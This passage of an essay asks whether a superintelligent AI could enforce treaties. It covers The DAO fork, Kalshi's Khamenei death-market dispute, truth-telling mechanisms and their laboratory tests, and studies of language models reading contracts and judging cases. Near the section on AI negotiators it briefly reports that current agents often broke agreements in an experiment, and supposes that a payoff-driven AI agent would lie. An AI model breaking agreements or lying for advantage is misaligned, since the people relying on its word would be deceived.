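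The fork overrode the contract, as a court does when it refuses to enforce a penalty. But the majority had no agreed procedure for doing this and no rule about when it was justified, so they decided a dispute over millions of dollars by choosing which software to run.

### Whether code can be ambiguous

Grimmelmann concludes more broadly that a program cannot fix its own meaning, because something outside it has to determine what its symbols do. In version 2.7.15 of the programming language Python, the expression 3/2 gives 1, while in version 3.7.1 it gives 1.5. Neither answer is a mistake, because the people who maintain and use Python agreed to change what the slash means. Likewise, a smart contract's code means whatever its blockchain's users have agreed it means, and they can change that agreement.

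The fork made The DAO's own terms ambiguous. They referred to code on "the Ethereum blockchain", which after the fork could mean either of two blockchains. Most people call one of them Ethereum, which Grimmelmann thinks is relevant but not conclusive. Bitcoin also split, in 2017, when its users disagreed about how much data each new block of transactions could contain.

Grimmelmann is right that code depends on a community, but ambiguity does not fully explain what happened to The DAO. Before the fork, people broadly agreed about what the code had done but disagreed about whether to let the result stand. This matters for a guarantor because clearer drafting reduces ambiguity but does not stop whoever controls the machine from overruling it.

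Supporters can reply that smart contracts routinely carry out ordinary payments without dispute, and that one spectacular failure is weak evidence about the rest. Grimmelmann himself accepts that smart contracts can be useful without being perfect, as written contracts have been for thousands of years. Raskin (2017), in *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, argues that they are a new form of self-help that courts and legislatures should not discourage, although judges may need to police extreme cases. Raskin calls a smart contract strong or weak according to how hard it is to revoke or change. By that measure, The DAO was weaker than its terms suggested, because a determined majority could reverse it within weeks.

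The reply is convincing for routine payments. But a treaty between rival powers would be more like The DAO, because the stakes would be high enough to make searching for mistakes worthwhile.

A superintelligent guarantor that checked the code before anyone signed would very probably have caught The DAO's coding error, which programmers now know to look for. It might also have proved mathematically that the code matched a written specification. But Grimmelmann points out that no proof can show that the specification corresponds to anything in the outside world, so the parties could still have specified the wrong thing.

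### A payout rule for a leader's death

A more recent dispute involved a fixed rule applied by a company, Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A "yes" contract normally pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and a "no" contract pays the reverse. In January 2026 Kalshi opened a market on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's Supreme Leader by various dates. Under the summary on the trading page, the market would resolve to "yes" if he left office before the deadline, according to the *Risch v Kalshi complaint* (2026), filed by two traders.

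*The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets* quotes an exception in the full rules. If Khamenei left office "solely because" he had died, both sides would receive payouts based on the last traded price before his death. If Kalshi considered that price unfair, a committee would set another. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, later explained that the company writes its rules to stop people from profiting from death, and that US-regulated exchanges may not offer markets that settle directly on death.

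American and Israeli strikes on Iran killed Khamenei on 28 February. By then Kalshi's market had attracted more than $54 million in trades, according to Michigan Public's *Prediction market trader 'Magamyman' made $553,000 on death of Iran's supreme leader* (2026). Kalshi's app showed one executive winnings of more than $63,000 on a $3,460 stake. Minutes later the company froze the market, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

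Kalshi settled the contracts at their prices at 1.14 a.m. Eastern time, when the first strike took place. Itay Golan held 1,436 "yes" contracts with a deadline of 1 April, for which he had paid $574.75 before fees. According to the *Golan v Kalshi complaint* (2026), Kalshi paid him 29 cents for each. His case shows how much depended on the rule for death:

| How the rules treat death | Golan receives | Holders of the matching "no" contracts receive |
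|---|---|---|
| As leaving office | $1,436.00 | 0 |
| As a reason to pay the last price, 29 cents | $416.44 | $1,019.56 |
| As not leaving office | 0 | $1,436.00 |

Kalshi had written the middle rule in advance, and Mansour said the company had not changed it, but applying it still required judgment. On the day of the strikes, Kalshi announced in a notice that the market would settle at the price when reports confirmed the death. According to InGame, a later notice corrected a "grammatical ambiguity" in the earlier one and referred to the price before the death itself. If a contract traded at 29 cents before the first strike and 68 cents when the news was confirmed, the choice between those moments would be worth 39 cents to its holder. Even the final version was open to dispute, because Khamenei could have died some time after the first strike.

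Kalshi then went beyond its own rule by refunding all fees and, according to Mansour, making up every trader's net loss, at a cost of $2.2 million. Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* describes the refunds as discretionary and reports that some traders still claimed to have lost money. Kalshi also acknowledged in an email that many users had not fully understood the rules. The plaintiffs in both lawsuits argue that the short summary had promised full payment and that Kalshi did not properly disclose the exception.

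On 2 March Kalshi filed a general rule for contracts about people who die. The default is still the last price before death, but if the events leading to the death affected trading, Kalshi can use a price from before traders knew of those events or could reasonably have anticipated them. If no price seems fair, a committee can set the amount, and nobody can appeal, according to PredictionDesk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print*. Kalshi responded to an awkward case by giving itself more explicit discretion. In Khamenei's case, the traders who sued say people widely expected a war because American warships had gathered near Iran. An exchange applying the new rule might therefore choose a price from well before the first strike.

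Kalshi could have used a simpler rule. Its terms for another contract state that death does not count as leaving office. The newsletter writer Molly White found that some of Kalshi's markets on public figures had a special rule for death while others had none. Breen reports that PredictIt, a rival platform, counted any way of vacating office and paid its "yes" holders in full.

Polymarket's overseas exchange also had no exception for death. Its traders instead disputed whether there had been "a consensus of credible reporting", which its rules relied on, by the deadline of 28 February. On 3 March they were still waiting for their money, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026).

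### Literal enforcement as a policy

A guarantor could promise always to enforce the terms literally. English judges can refuse to enforce an excessive penalty, but a guarantor need not have that power. The promise would still be a policy that favours some parties over others. It would benefit whoever is best at finding mistakes in the text, and whoever was hurt by a mistake would bear the loss.

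Suppose states A and B each own a million AI chips. Under their treaty, the guarantor switches off 100,000 of a state's chips for a year whenever a certified meter reports a training run above the cap. A's meter develops a fault and sends the same report ten times in one night. A guarantor that applies the terms literally switches off all of A's chips. If the guarantor treats the ten reports as one, A keeps 900,000 chips, but the guarantor has decided that the parties meant to penalize each run rather than each report.

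The parties might reasonably prefer a guarantor that applies their agreement literally, accepting an occasional absurd result in exchange for certainty, as The DAO's investors had formally done. Such consent means more when the parties understand the risk, and two governments with good lawyers and AI systems would probably understand it much better than most of Kalshi's customers did.

A and B might still change their minds when they saw the absurd result. Most of Ethereum's users abandoned the literal terms within about five weeks, and Kalshi added to its own within a day. A guarantor too powerful for anyone to overrule would hold A and B to their original choice, as intended, but A would then lose all its chips because of a broken meter.

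The parties could delay each sanction for a month and let a vote cancel it. The DAO's investors recovered their ether only because they had a similar delay and because the attacker could not veto the fork. With two states, B could refuse to cancel a sanction that disabled its rival, A. If the treaty gave the vote to other countries, those countries would decide whether A kept its chips.

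## A mechanism that lets the parties settle the remedy afterwards, and its laboratory tests

Many of the disputes discussed so far arose because the parties had not described some event well enough in advance. Economists have proposed that the parties instead agree in advance on a game to play after the event, with rules that give each of them a reason to report the truth. The enforcer only carries out the result. This is probably the best theoretical case for an enforcer that decides nothing. In laboratories, though, people who played such games often lied, and in one version most of those caught lying paid extra to punish the partner who had exposed them.

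### A contract about gains and losses

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, build on the fact that parties care about events because of what those events are worth to them. Two states may have no idea which technologies will exist in ten years but still be able to estimate the chance that some discovery will greatly benefit one of them and harm the other. They could write their agreement in terms of gains and losses, for example by agreeing that, whatever turns up, they will choose the option with the largest combined gain and split that gain equally. They would fill in the physical details later, when they knew them.

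The obvious problem is that a state that has gained a lot will say it has gained little. Maskin and Tirole borrow their solution from Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, who showed that in most economic settings a game of no more than three stages can produce almost any outcome its designers want. Using such games, Maskin and Tirole prove that parties who cannot describe future events can do as well as parties who can. Economists call this the irrelevance theorem. It rests on several assumptions:

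- The parties can put probabilities on their future gains and losses, and they agree on those probabilities.
- After the event, both know what happened and what it is worth to each of them.
- The enforcer can check whether a proposed action is possible.
- Each party works out correctly what the other will do next, and trusts the other to do the same.
- The parties cannot renegotiate, at least in the basic version.
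- The agreement does not depend on facts that no longer affect what either party wants.

### A report, a challenge and a test

Suppose a buyer and a seller agree to trade a good that will turn out to be worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer. They want the price to be half the value. Both will know the value when the time comes, but the enforcer will not. The numbers and rules come from Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*:

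1. The buyer reports a value of 70 or 20.
2. If the seller accepts the report, they trade at half the reported value, which is 35 or 10.
3. If the seller challenges the report, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and receives a new offer. The new price is 75 after a report of 70, and 25 after a report of 20.
4. If the buyer takes the offer, the seller receives both the price and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 25, both fines go to a third party, and nobody gets the good.

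The main results are these, with the buyer's first in each pair:

| What happens | Good worth 70 | Good worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer reports 70, no challenge | 35, 35 | −15, 35 |
| Buyer reports 70, seller challenges, buyer refuses the offer | −25, −25 | −25, −25 |
| Buyer reports 20, no challenge | 60, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Buyer reports 20, seller challenges, buyer takes the offer | 20, 50 | −30, 50 |
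| Buyer reports 20, seller challenges, buyer refuses the offer | −25, −25 | −25, −25 |

The game is easiest to solve from the last move backwards. If the good is worth 70 and the buyer has reported 20, a challenged buyer does better by taking the offer (20) than by refusing it (−25). The seller can foresee this and therefore challenges, earning 50 instead of 10. The buyer can foresee the challenge, and so does better by telling the truth (35) than by lying (20).

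If the good is worth 20, an honest buyer would refuse to pay 25 for it. A seller who challenged would lose 25 instead of earning 10, so the seller does not challenge. After a report of 20, only a buyer who has lied wants to take the new offer, so the offer tests whether the report was honest.

The enforcer never learns what the good is worth. It reads a number, checks whether the seller objected and, if necessary, reads a yes or no. If both sides play as the theory predicts, neither pays a fine.

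States could use the same game for a breach that no menu lists. Suppose states A and B have a treaty, and A finds a way to make an approved AI model much more capable without any training, a method the treaty does not mention. The two states have agreed that a state with an unlisted advantage must either pay the other state half of the advantage's value or give it up. A reports the value, and B can challenge the report. The guarantor can then set the payment without valuing the method itself, which none of the menus discussed so far would have allowed.

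Maskin and Tirole add a step for events that nobody could describe beforehand. The reporting party also lists the actions that are now possible and what each is worth to both sides. The other party can challenge the list by naming an action it omits or showing that an action on it is impossible. This process could take a huge amount of work, so Maskin and Tirole offer a shortcut in which one party proposes a single action and the other accepts it, with the full game kept in reserve as a threat.

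### What the game cannot find out

Even if everyone plays perfectly, the enforcer still has to judge whether an action is possible, which can be contentious. If A says it cannot switch off the new method without also switching off its hospitals, somebody must decide whether an action that would do so much harm counts as impossible.

The last assumption in the list causes more trouble for sanctions. Maskin and Tirole illustrate it with a worker who makes a widget of high or low quality. Effort makes high quality more likely and also turns the widget blue, while a lazy worker's widget is red. Neither party cares about the colour. If the parties could foresee it, they would pay the worker for a blue widget, whatever its quality. If they could not, no game played afterwards would reveal it, because the colour makes no difference to what either party now wants. They would then have to base the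 pay on quality, and a hard worker might go unpaid through bad luck.

A state's intent is rather like the colour of the widget. Suppose A has exceeded a training cap, and the resulting model is worth the same to A and does the same harm to B whether the breach was deliberate or accidental. A and B then rank the possible remedies the same way in both cases, so the game has the same solution. The game can reveal how much A gained but not whether A meant to cheat. If the parties want harsher sanctions for deliberate breaches, they must describe "deliberate" in advance, and the guarantor must apply that description. The game is therefore much better suited to sharing gains or compensating losses than to applying the menu of eighteen sanctions, which graded breaches partly by intent.

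Courts would also find the game odd to enforce. Kornhauser and MacLeod (2010), in *Contracts between Legal Persons*, observe that economists' models sometimes assume enforcement that American law does not provide, particularly when a contract requires someone to act in a certain way. Courts might also fill gaps in the game's rules or, in England, strike out the fines as penalties. Developers could build a guarantor that enforces the game as written, which is an advantage for this design.

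### When both sides would rather tear up the contract

The fines work only if the parties expect to pay them. Suppose the good is worth 70, the buyer has reported 20, and the seller has challenged. If the buyer refuses the offer, each side loses 25 and the good is wasted. Before that happens, they could agree to waive the fines and trade. Together they would have 70 instead of −50, a gain of 120.

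If they split this gain equally, each ends up with 35, so the buyer does no worse by lying than by telling the truth. If the buyer bargains better and takes two-thirds of the gain, it ends up with 55, so it does better by lying. The seller still gets 15, more than the 10 it would earn by staying quiet.

The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore developed this objection, as did Ilya Segal. Their models allow for a vast number of possible events. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, acknowledges that in these models such a game leaves the parties no better off than they would be with no contract.

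Maskin and Tirole reply that rational parties could stop themselves from renegotiating. They could register the contract publicly and play the game in front of an arbitrator. They could also agree that if either produces evidence of a second contract, the other must pay a large penalty and the second contract is void. Each would then have a reason to report a second contract, so neither would risk signing one.

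An AI guarantor would make this reply more convincing, because a side deal is hard to rely on if a single authority enforces every agreement and can refuse to enforce that one. But the guarantor would sometimes have to carry out a wasteful result that both parties were asking it to stop, even though it is meant to serve their choices. It would also have to recognise disguised side deals. Maskin and Tirole credit Hart with the example of a buyer and seller who get around their contract by trading through a middleman. Some trades with outsiders are legitimate, so the guarantor would have to distinguish them from disguised side deals or ban all trades with outsiders. Maskin and Tirole suggest using a total ban only as a punishment, when a party has departed from the expected play.

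Maskin also offers a solution that allows renegotiation. In his version of the game, the penalty for a failed challenge is a bet with equal chances of winning or losing the same large sum. The other party takes the other side of the bet, so it gains nothing on average and has no reason to make a valid challenge fail. A party that dislikes risk will still want to avoid the bet.

For example, suppose a state has 100 units of resources and values each tenfold increase equally, as both sides do in Forethought's example. Betting 90 units at even odds would leave it with 190 or 10. The state would find this as bad as a certain loss of about 56, because the geometric mean of 190 and 10 is about 44. The mathematics is sound, but a legislature seems unlikely to ratify a treaty that stakes most of the country's wealth on a coin toss.

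### A small doubt about the facts

The game also depends on each side knowing the value and knowing that the other knows it. Aghion and co-authors argued in 2012 that even a tiny departure from this condition can ruin the result, and Aghion and colleagues restate the argument for the example above.

Suppose the buyer and seller each receive a private signal of the good's value, and each signal is right 95 per cent of the time. The buyer gets a low signal and honestly reports 20, but the seller challenges the report. If the buyer believes that sellers challenge only when their own signal is high, it concludes that the seller's signal was high. Either signal could be wrong, so the good is worth 45 on average, and the buyer takes the offer at 25.

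A seller with a low signal can work this out too, and can earn 50 instead of 10 by challenging an honest report. So there is no stable outcome in which both sides are always honest. More accurate signals do not help. Even if they were wrong only one time in a million, a buyer who took the challenge as evidence of a conflict would still not know which signal was wrong.

Two governments would rarely have identical estimates of what a new AI method was worth. A guarantor could try to fix this by giving both the same evidence, but if it could measure the value well enough to remove all doubt, it could set the payment itself without the game.

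### Students who feared an unfair challenge

Aghion and colleagues tested the game at the University of Melbourne in 2009. In the main experiment, 348 students played for real money as either buyer or seller. Each played ten rounds in which both sides knew the value for certain, and ten in which their private signals were right 95 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the session.

Even when the good's value was certain, buyers of a good worth 70 reported 20 in 30.8 per cent of cases. The later stages went almost as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4 per cent of these lies and fewer than 5 per cent of honest reports, and buyers caught lying took the new offer more than 90 per cent of the time. Lying therefore usually lost buyers money, yet about one buyer in ten lied in every round.

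The reason seems to be fear. In follow-up sessions with 90 people, Aghion and colleagues paid buyers to estimate the chance of a challenge accurately. On average, buyers thought they had a 30.4 per cent chance of being challenged after an honest report of 70, when the true rate was 9.1 per cent. They also thought that sellers would challenge 58.7 per cent of lies, when the true rate was 85 per cent. With these averages, a buyer of a good worth 70 could expect to earn the following amounts:

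| Chance of a challenge | Honest report | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rate | 29.5 | 26.0 |
| Rate buyers expected | 16.8 | 36.5 |

Buyers earned slightly more by telling the truth, but the average buyer expected to earn more than twice as much by lying. Most of the buyers who told the truth also expected lying to earn them more. So much of the honesty in the experiment probably came from the students' scruples rather than the fines.

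Aghion and colleagues then removed the seller's power to challenge a report of 70. In sessions where students played the rounds with certainty last, lies fell to 7.1 per cent. This is encouraging, but the simpler game works only where, roughly, the facts affect just one side's preferences.

Doubt about the value was damaging, as the theory predicts. Buyers with a high signal lied in 45.9 per cent of cases when signals were 95 per cent accurate and in 52.2 per cent when they were 90 per cent accurate. Sellers with a low signal challenged about a fifth of low reports, compared with 4.8 per cent when the value was certain. In a further test, signals that were 99 per cent accurate led to about as many lies as signals that were 95 per cent accurate.

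Governments would prepare much better than student subjects do. Maskin suggested to Aghion and colleagues that parties who design their own contract might discuss beforehand how to play it, which could reduce their fear of unfair challenges. Such discussion would do less to reduce doubts about the value itself.

### Small lies and cheap revenge

Anger turned out to be a problem as well. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, tested a version in which a seller could work hard to make a good more valuable, and the buyer could then understate its value by a little or a lot. Each fine was 250. Suppose the good is worth 260 to the buyer. Leaving out the cost of the seller's work, the results of an honest report and of a small lie are these:

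| What happens | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer reports 260, no challenge | 70 | 190 |
| Buyer reports 240, no challenge | 85 | 175 |
| Buyer reports 240, seller challenges, buyer takes the offer | −235 | 495 |
| Buyer reports 240, seller challenges, buyer refuses the offer | −250 | −250 |

A buyer who has been caught should take the offer, because refusing costs another 15, but refusing also makes the seller 745 worse off. In the *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021), Fehr and colleagues calculate that a buyer needs only a slight taste for revenge to refuse. Honest reporting breaks down if the buyer would give up just over two cents to take a dollar from the seller, unless the seller is exceptionally vengeful.

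Many buyers seem to have had that taste. In the 2014 paper, buyers refused the offer about 80 per cent of the time. Sellers expected this and left most small lies unchallenged, so buyers kept telling them. When Fehr and colleagues let pairs opt out of the game, most did.

Fehr and colleagues tried to repair the mechanism in two ways. Giving buyers a larger reward for honesty reduced the small lies, but only 35 per cent of pairs kept the mechanism when they had the choice. Smaller fines did not help much either. Buyers told the truth only 34.5 per cent of the time and still refused 65 per cent of offers after small lies, and 36 per cent of pairs kept the mechanism.

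A later redesign worked much better. Both sides report the value at the same time, and if the reports differ, the seller pays a fine at once and then decides whether to challenge. The fine makes honest sellers angry just when they should challenge a lie, so they fear the buyer's revenge less. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, report high rates of truth-telling and efficiency with this version. Players with certain temperaments could still both settle on the same false report. Fehr and colleagues conclude that designers must fit a mechanism to the people who will use it. For a treaty, somebody would have to estimate how vengeful two governments were likely to be, perhaps decades before they used the mechanism.

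### Whether AI negotiators would play better

AI systems that negotiated for states might behave more like the players in the theory than the students did. They could easily reason backwards through three stages, and they need not take a challenge personally. Many students lied because they feared unfair challenges, and AI systems might not have that fear if they could also inspect each other's reasoning. Current agents give less reason for confidence, because those in Sajja and Zimmermann's catering experiment often broke their agreements.

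Better reasoning would not help with every problem. In Melbourne, many people told the truth although they expected to lose by it. An AI agent with the same beliefs that cared only about its payoff would have lied. The problem of doubt does not come from poor reasoning, and a sharper player is more likely to notice that it can profit by challenging an honest report. AI agents could also renegotiate in seconds, which would make it harder for their governments to commit to the fines.

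Revenge between states can also be rational. The theory assumes that each party cares only about its own gains and losses, but a state competing for military power may want its rival to lose. It might willingly lose 15 to make the rival lose 745. An AI negotiator that faithfully served such a state would refuse the offer as readily as an angry student, but it would do so to advance the state's aims.

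### Letting the victim choose

A much simpler way to settle the remedy afterwards is to let the victim pick from a short menu. In *Incomplete Contracts with Asymmetric Information*, Avraham and Liu (2006) compare two contracts. One gives a buyer whose seller fails to deliver an agreed sum and nothing else, while the other lets the buyer either take the sum or insist on delivery. Avraham and Liu assume that the seller cannot observe what delivery is worth to the buyer, that the buyer cannot observe what it costs the seller, and that the two do not renegotiate.

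Suppose the price of the restaurant's oven is £8,000, and the supplier must pay £2,000 if it decides not to deliver. The supplier then loses £10,000 by not delivering, the £8,000 price plus the £2,000 payment, so it breaks the contract whenever delivery would cost it more than £10,000. By the delivery date, the oven is equally likely to be worth £6,000 or £14,000 to the restaurant, and a shortage of parts has raised the supplier's cost to £12,000.

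If the agreed sum is the only remedy, the supplier pays it and the restaurant gets no oven. If the restaurant can choose, it insists on delivery when the oven is worth £14,000, and the two together are £2,000 better off. But if the shortage had raised the cost to £17,000, insisting would leave them £3,000 worse off. In general, Avraham and Liu find that the choice is worth having when

E(*v* | *v* ≥ *k*) > E(*c* | *c* ≥ *k*),

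where *v* is the value to the buyer, *c* is the seller's cost and *k* is the total that the seller gives up by not delivering, here £10,000. In words, when both figures are above *k*, the buyer's value must on average be higher than the seller's cost.

The parties can improve on this by making the buyer pay extra to insist on delivery, so that the buyer insists only when it really needs the goods. They can also take turns, each overruling the other by paying more. In an earlier version of the paper, Avraham and Liu (2005) estimate that an ordinary contract achieves about 90 per cent of the ideal efficiency on average, and that four rounds of such options achieve 96 per cent.

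With such a menu, the enforcer does not choose the remedy or need to know what anything is worth. But the parties have to say clearly that the victim has a choice. In 2002 an Illinois court refused to order the sale of a townhouse because the contract made the agreed damages the buyer's "sole remedy". When a contract does not say whether other remedies are available, American courts usually, but not always, let the victim ask for performance, and Avraham and Liu could find no clear reason for the difference. Even when a contract explicitly let the victim choose between the agreed sum and its actual losses, courts used to refuse the choice and treat the agreed sum as a penalty, though more recent courts have been readier to accept such clauses.

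If the victim chose the remedy, the guarantor would have no say in it, but would still have to decide whether there had been a breach and who the victim was. The choice would also give the victim power over the other side. Suppose A breaks a cap, and B may either take a payment of 30 or have the guarantor switch off some of A's chips, a loss of 150 for A that brings B no direct benefit. B will take the payment if it cares only about its own resources. It will have the chips switched off if it values each unit of A's loss at more than a quarter of a unit of its own gain. Even if B wanted only money, it could threaten to have the chips switched off and demand 100 for not doing so, much as Britain, France and Germany could set conditions for calling off the snapback. A might then pay more than three times the listed sum.

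## AI systems as readers of agreed terms

Even when the victim picks the remedy, somebody has to read the agreement to decide whether there was a breach. Human readers disagree partly because they overlook clauses, get tired and sympathise with one side. A superintelligent guarantor would presumably have fewer of these weaknesses, so letting it read the agreement might remove the remaining need for judgment. Language models already interpret contracts and decide test cases, and recent experiments suggest that they are becoming very consistent. But two consistent models can still reach different conclusions, and some questions about an agreement may have no answer that better reading could find.

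### One question in nine forms

In 2024 a US appeal court considered whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked language models what the word ordinarily means and described doing so in a separate opinion. Arbel and Hoffman proposed this use of models in *Generative Interpretation*, a 2024 article, and thought it already good enough for many contract disputes. Newsom was more cautious and, according to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, did not want judges to ask a chatbot the exact question that a case presents.

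Small changes in wording often changed the answers of models of that period. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 hypothetical disputes based on real insurance policies, and worded the question about each dispute in nine ways. One version asked whether the policyholder was covered, another whether he was not covered, and another whether the model disagreed that he was covered. A reliable reader would reach the same result each time. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same result in all nine versions. GPT-4 accounted for five of these, and at least eight of its nine answers agreed in 68 of the 138 disputes.

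Some of these questions would confuse people too. But even without the four forms that caused the most trouble, the models all gave the same answer only a third of the time. Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with more than 1,300 Americans who had answered similar questions. At best, GPT-4's answers matched the majority view in 83 per cent of disputes, while always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61 per cent. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint into her walls, and her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4's answer leaned strongly towards coverage, but only 17 per cent of people thought she was covered.

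GPT-4 dates from 2023, and most of the other models had not been trained to reason before answering, a method that came later. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, and even weaker evidence about a superintelligence.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) examined the examples that supporters of AI interpretation had used and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt could change who won. They call this the "reliability gap". They also describe an "epistemic gap", which remains if a method gives the same answer every time but measures the wrong thing. They compare this to a rigorous survey that asks people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the sun is. Engineers can close the reliability gap by building a more consistent model, but a better model does not automatically close the epistemic gap, because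 somebody must first decide what it is supposed to measure.

### Judges without sympathy

Models look much steadier when they decide whole cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, whose decisions depended strongly on precedent. Students in the earlier experiment had behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model act more like a human judge, with little success.

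In a later experiment, human judges and AI models decided which American state's law governed a car accident. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of an April 2026 lecture by Posner, reports that the human judges reached inconsistent results and made some mistakes, while the models made none. GPT-5 gave the formally correct answer every time, whether the doctrine was a strict rule or a flexible standard.

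The result for the flexible standard is harder to assess because such a standard deliberately gives judges discretion. A judge who departs from the formal answer may be using that discretion rather than making an error. Posner and Saran, quoted in Norton and Rapoport (2025), argue that this apparent weakness of human judges is a strength, because they can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome.

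Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar rigidity in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which are now at least a year old. Their six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, compared the models with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. The models' answers varied far less than people's. Unlike people, who balanced law and justice, the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice.

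Suppose a guarantor behaved like these models in the case of the faulty meter that sent the same report ten times. If it were instructed to follow the text, state A would lose all its chips. If it were instructed to be fair, A would probably keep 900,000 chips. The guarantor would be consistent under either instruction, but whoever wrote the instruction would have decided the case, probably without considering meters.

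Consistency also does not guarantee accuracy. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models attempted the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. On average, they got 72 per cent of the facts right, but less than 40 per cent of the legal reasoning. When another model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners. Newer models would probably do better, but parties who relied on one AI system to check another could also find that its assessments differed from a human's.

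### Steady models that disagree

Some lawyers value predictability enough to want machines to decide disputes. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, describe Arbitrus, an AI arbitrator that settles a dispute for a flat $10,000. In a test on 100 invented disputes, they found no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources. They were testing their own product, and these counts don't measure whether another competent arbitrator would have ruled for the same side.

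The name "Judge.AI" comes from Kieffaber's earlier idea of a legal system in which anyone could ask an AI whether a planned action was lawful and rely on the answer afterwards. A guarantor could offer states the same service. In the case of the model trained in two countries, A and B could have asked beforehand whether the plan involved one training run or two, and amended the treaty if they disliked the answer, which would be much better than learning it from a sanction.

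Gandall and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an AI judge need not be subjective if subjectivity is just unpredictability. That is a mistake, because a reader that makes the same contestable choice every time can be predictable and still subjective.

An experiment on breach of contract illustrates the difference. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, describes how he and a colleague asked five models whether a party should break a contract when a better offer comes along and it can fully compensate the other side. Rizner works for a company that sells legal software. In 158,388 decisions, every model correctly calculated that breach pays once the offer reaches about $2,001. Their advice was nevertheless very different:

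| Model | How often it advised breach | Change when told to act as the client's attorney |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | −21.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | +24.4 points |

GPT-5 was perfectly consistent and Claude Opus 4.1 nearly so, but they gave opposite advice on the same facts. Rizner relates this to an old dispute about whether a contract is a moral promise or an option to perform or pay. When the contract set an agreed sum for breach, the models were on average 8.9 percentage points more likely to recommend breach, as if the parties had put a price on it. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may differ less.

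Advising a client is different from enforcing a contract, but the same disagreement could affect a guarantor. Suppose a treaty denies certain benefits to any state that acts "in bad faith", and state A deliberately exceeds a training cap and willingly accepts the listed loss of 25 per cent of its chips. The guarantor might find no bad faith if it saw the sanction as a price, but might withdraw the benefits as well if it saw the cap as a promise.

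Consistency can also raise the stakes of a disputed reading. Suppose that 60 out of 100 competent panels would treat the split training as one deliberate run for which B shares responsibility, and would take 5 per cent of B's chips. The other 40 would find two lawful runs and take nothing. B's expected loss before a randomly chosen panel is 3 per cent. A perfectly consistent guarantor would take either 5 per cent or nothing in every similar case. States with identical cases would at least get identical results, but those results would all depend on a single choice of reading.

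### Whose reading to predict

The guarantor might avoid choosing by predicting how other people would read the words. Newsom hoped that models trained on enormous amounts of text could show how ordinary people use a term. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the claim that such evidence would make judges' own choices matter less.

Suppose a superintelligence could predict perfectly how any group would answer. It finds that 70 per cent of AI engineers would call the split training one run, because the same model continued to learn from the same data, while 65 per cent of treaty lawyers would call it two, because each government had reported a separate piece of work. The guarantor still has to decide which group's usage counts. The parties could specify a group in the treaty, but they would then need to define who is an engineer and how large a majority is enough.

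*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model what a disputed term means assumes there is one correct answer. A judge would ordinarily compare several definitions, weigh the policy considerations and justify choosing one of the definitions. If a model returns only one answer, the user doesn't see that there was a choice to make.

Some words also set a standard for how people should behave. According to *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025), legal scholars disagree about whether "reasonable" behaviour means what a community considers ideal or a mixture of that ideal and what people actually do. "Proportionate" in a treaty raises the same difficulty. If the word refers to how states ought to behave, even a perfect forecast of what most people would consider proportionate does not show that a sanction is proportionate.

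### Hart and Dworkin on hard cases

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. Hart called this uncertainty about what general words cover "open texture". He thought that existing law gives no complete answer in such cases, so judges have to choose and thereby make a little new law.

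Hart gave two reasons for open texture. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. A superintelligence could help greatly with foreseeing cases while a treaty is being drafted, but after signing it can do less about what the parties left undecided.

Suppose the parties to an AI treaty want to prevent superintelligence but also want people to keep using approved models. A state then makes an approved model far more capable by having it keep notes on its own work. The two aims now conflict, and the parties never decided which mattered more, so the guarantor could not find the answer even by reading every memo from the negotiations or every negotiator's mind.

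The AI enforcer could try to work out which ranking the parties would have chosen. But it would have to decide when this imaginary negotiation takes place and what the parties know at the time. If A was the weaker state at signing and is now the stronger, a negotiation set at signing could lead to different terms than one set today.

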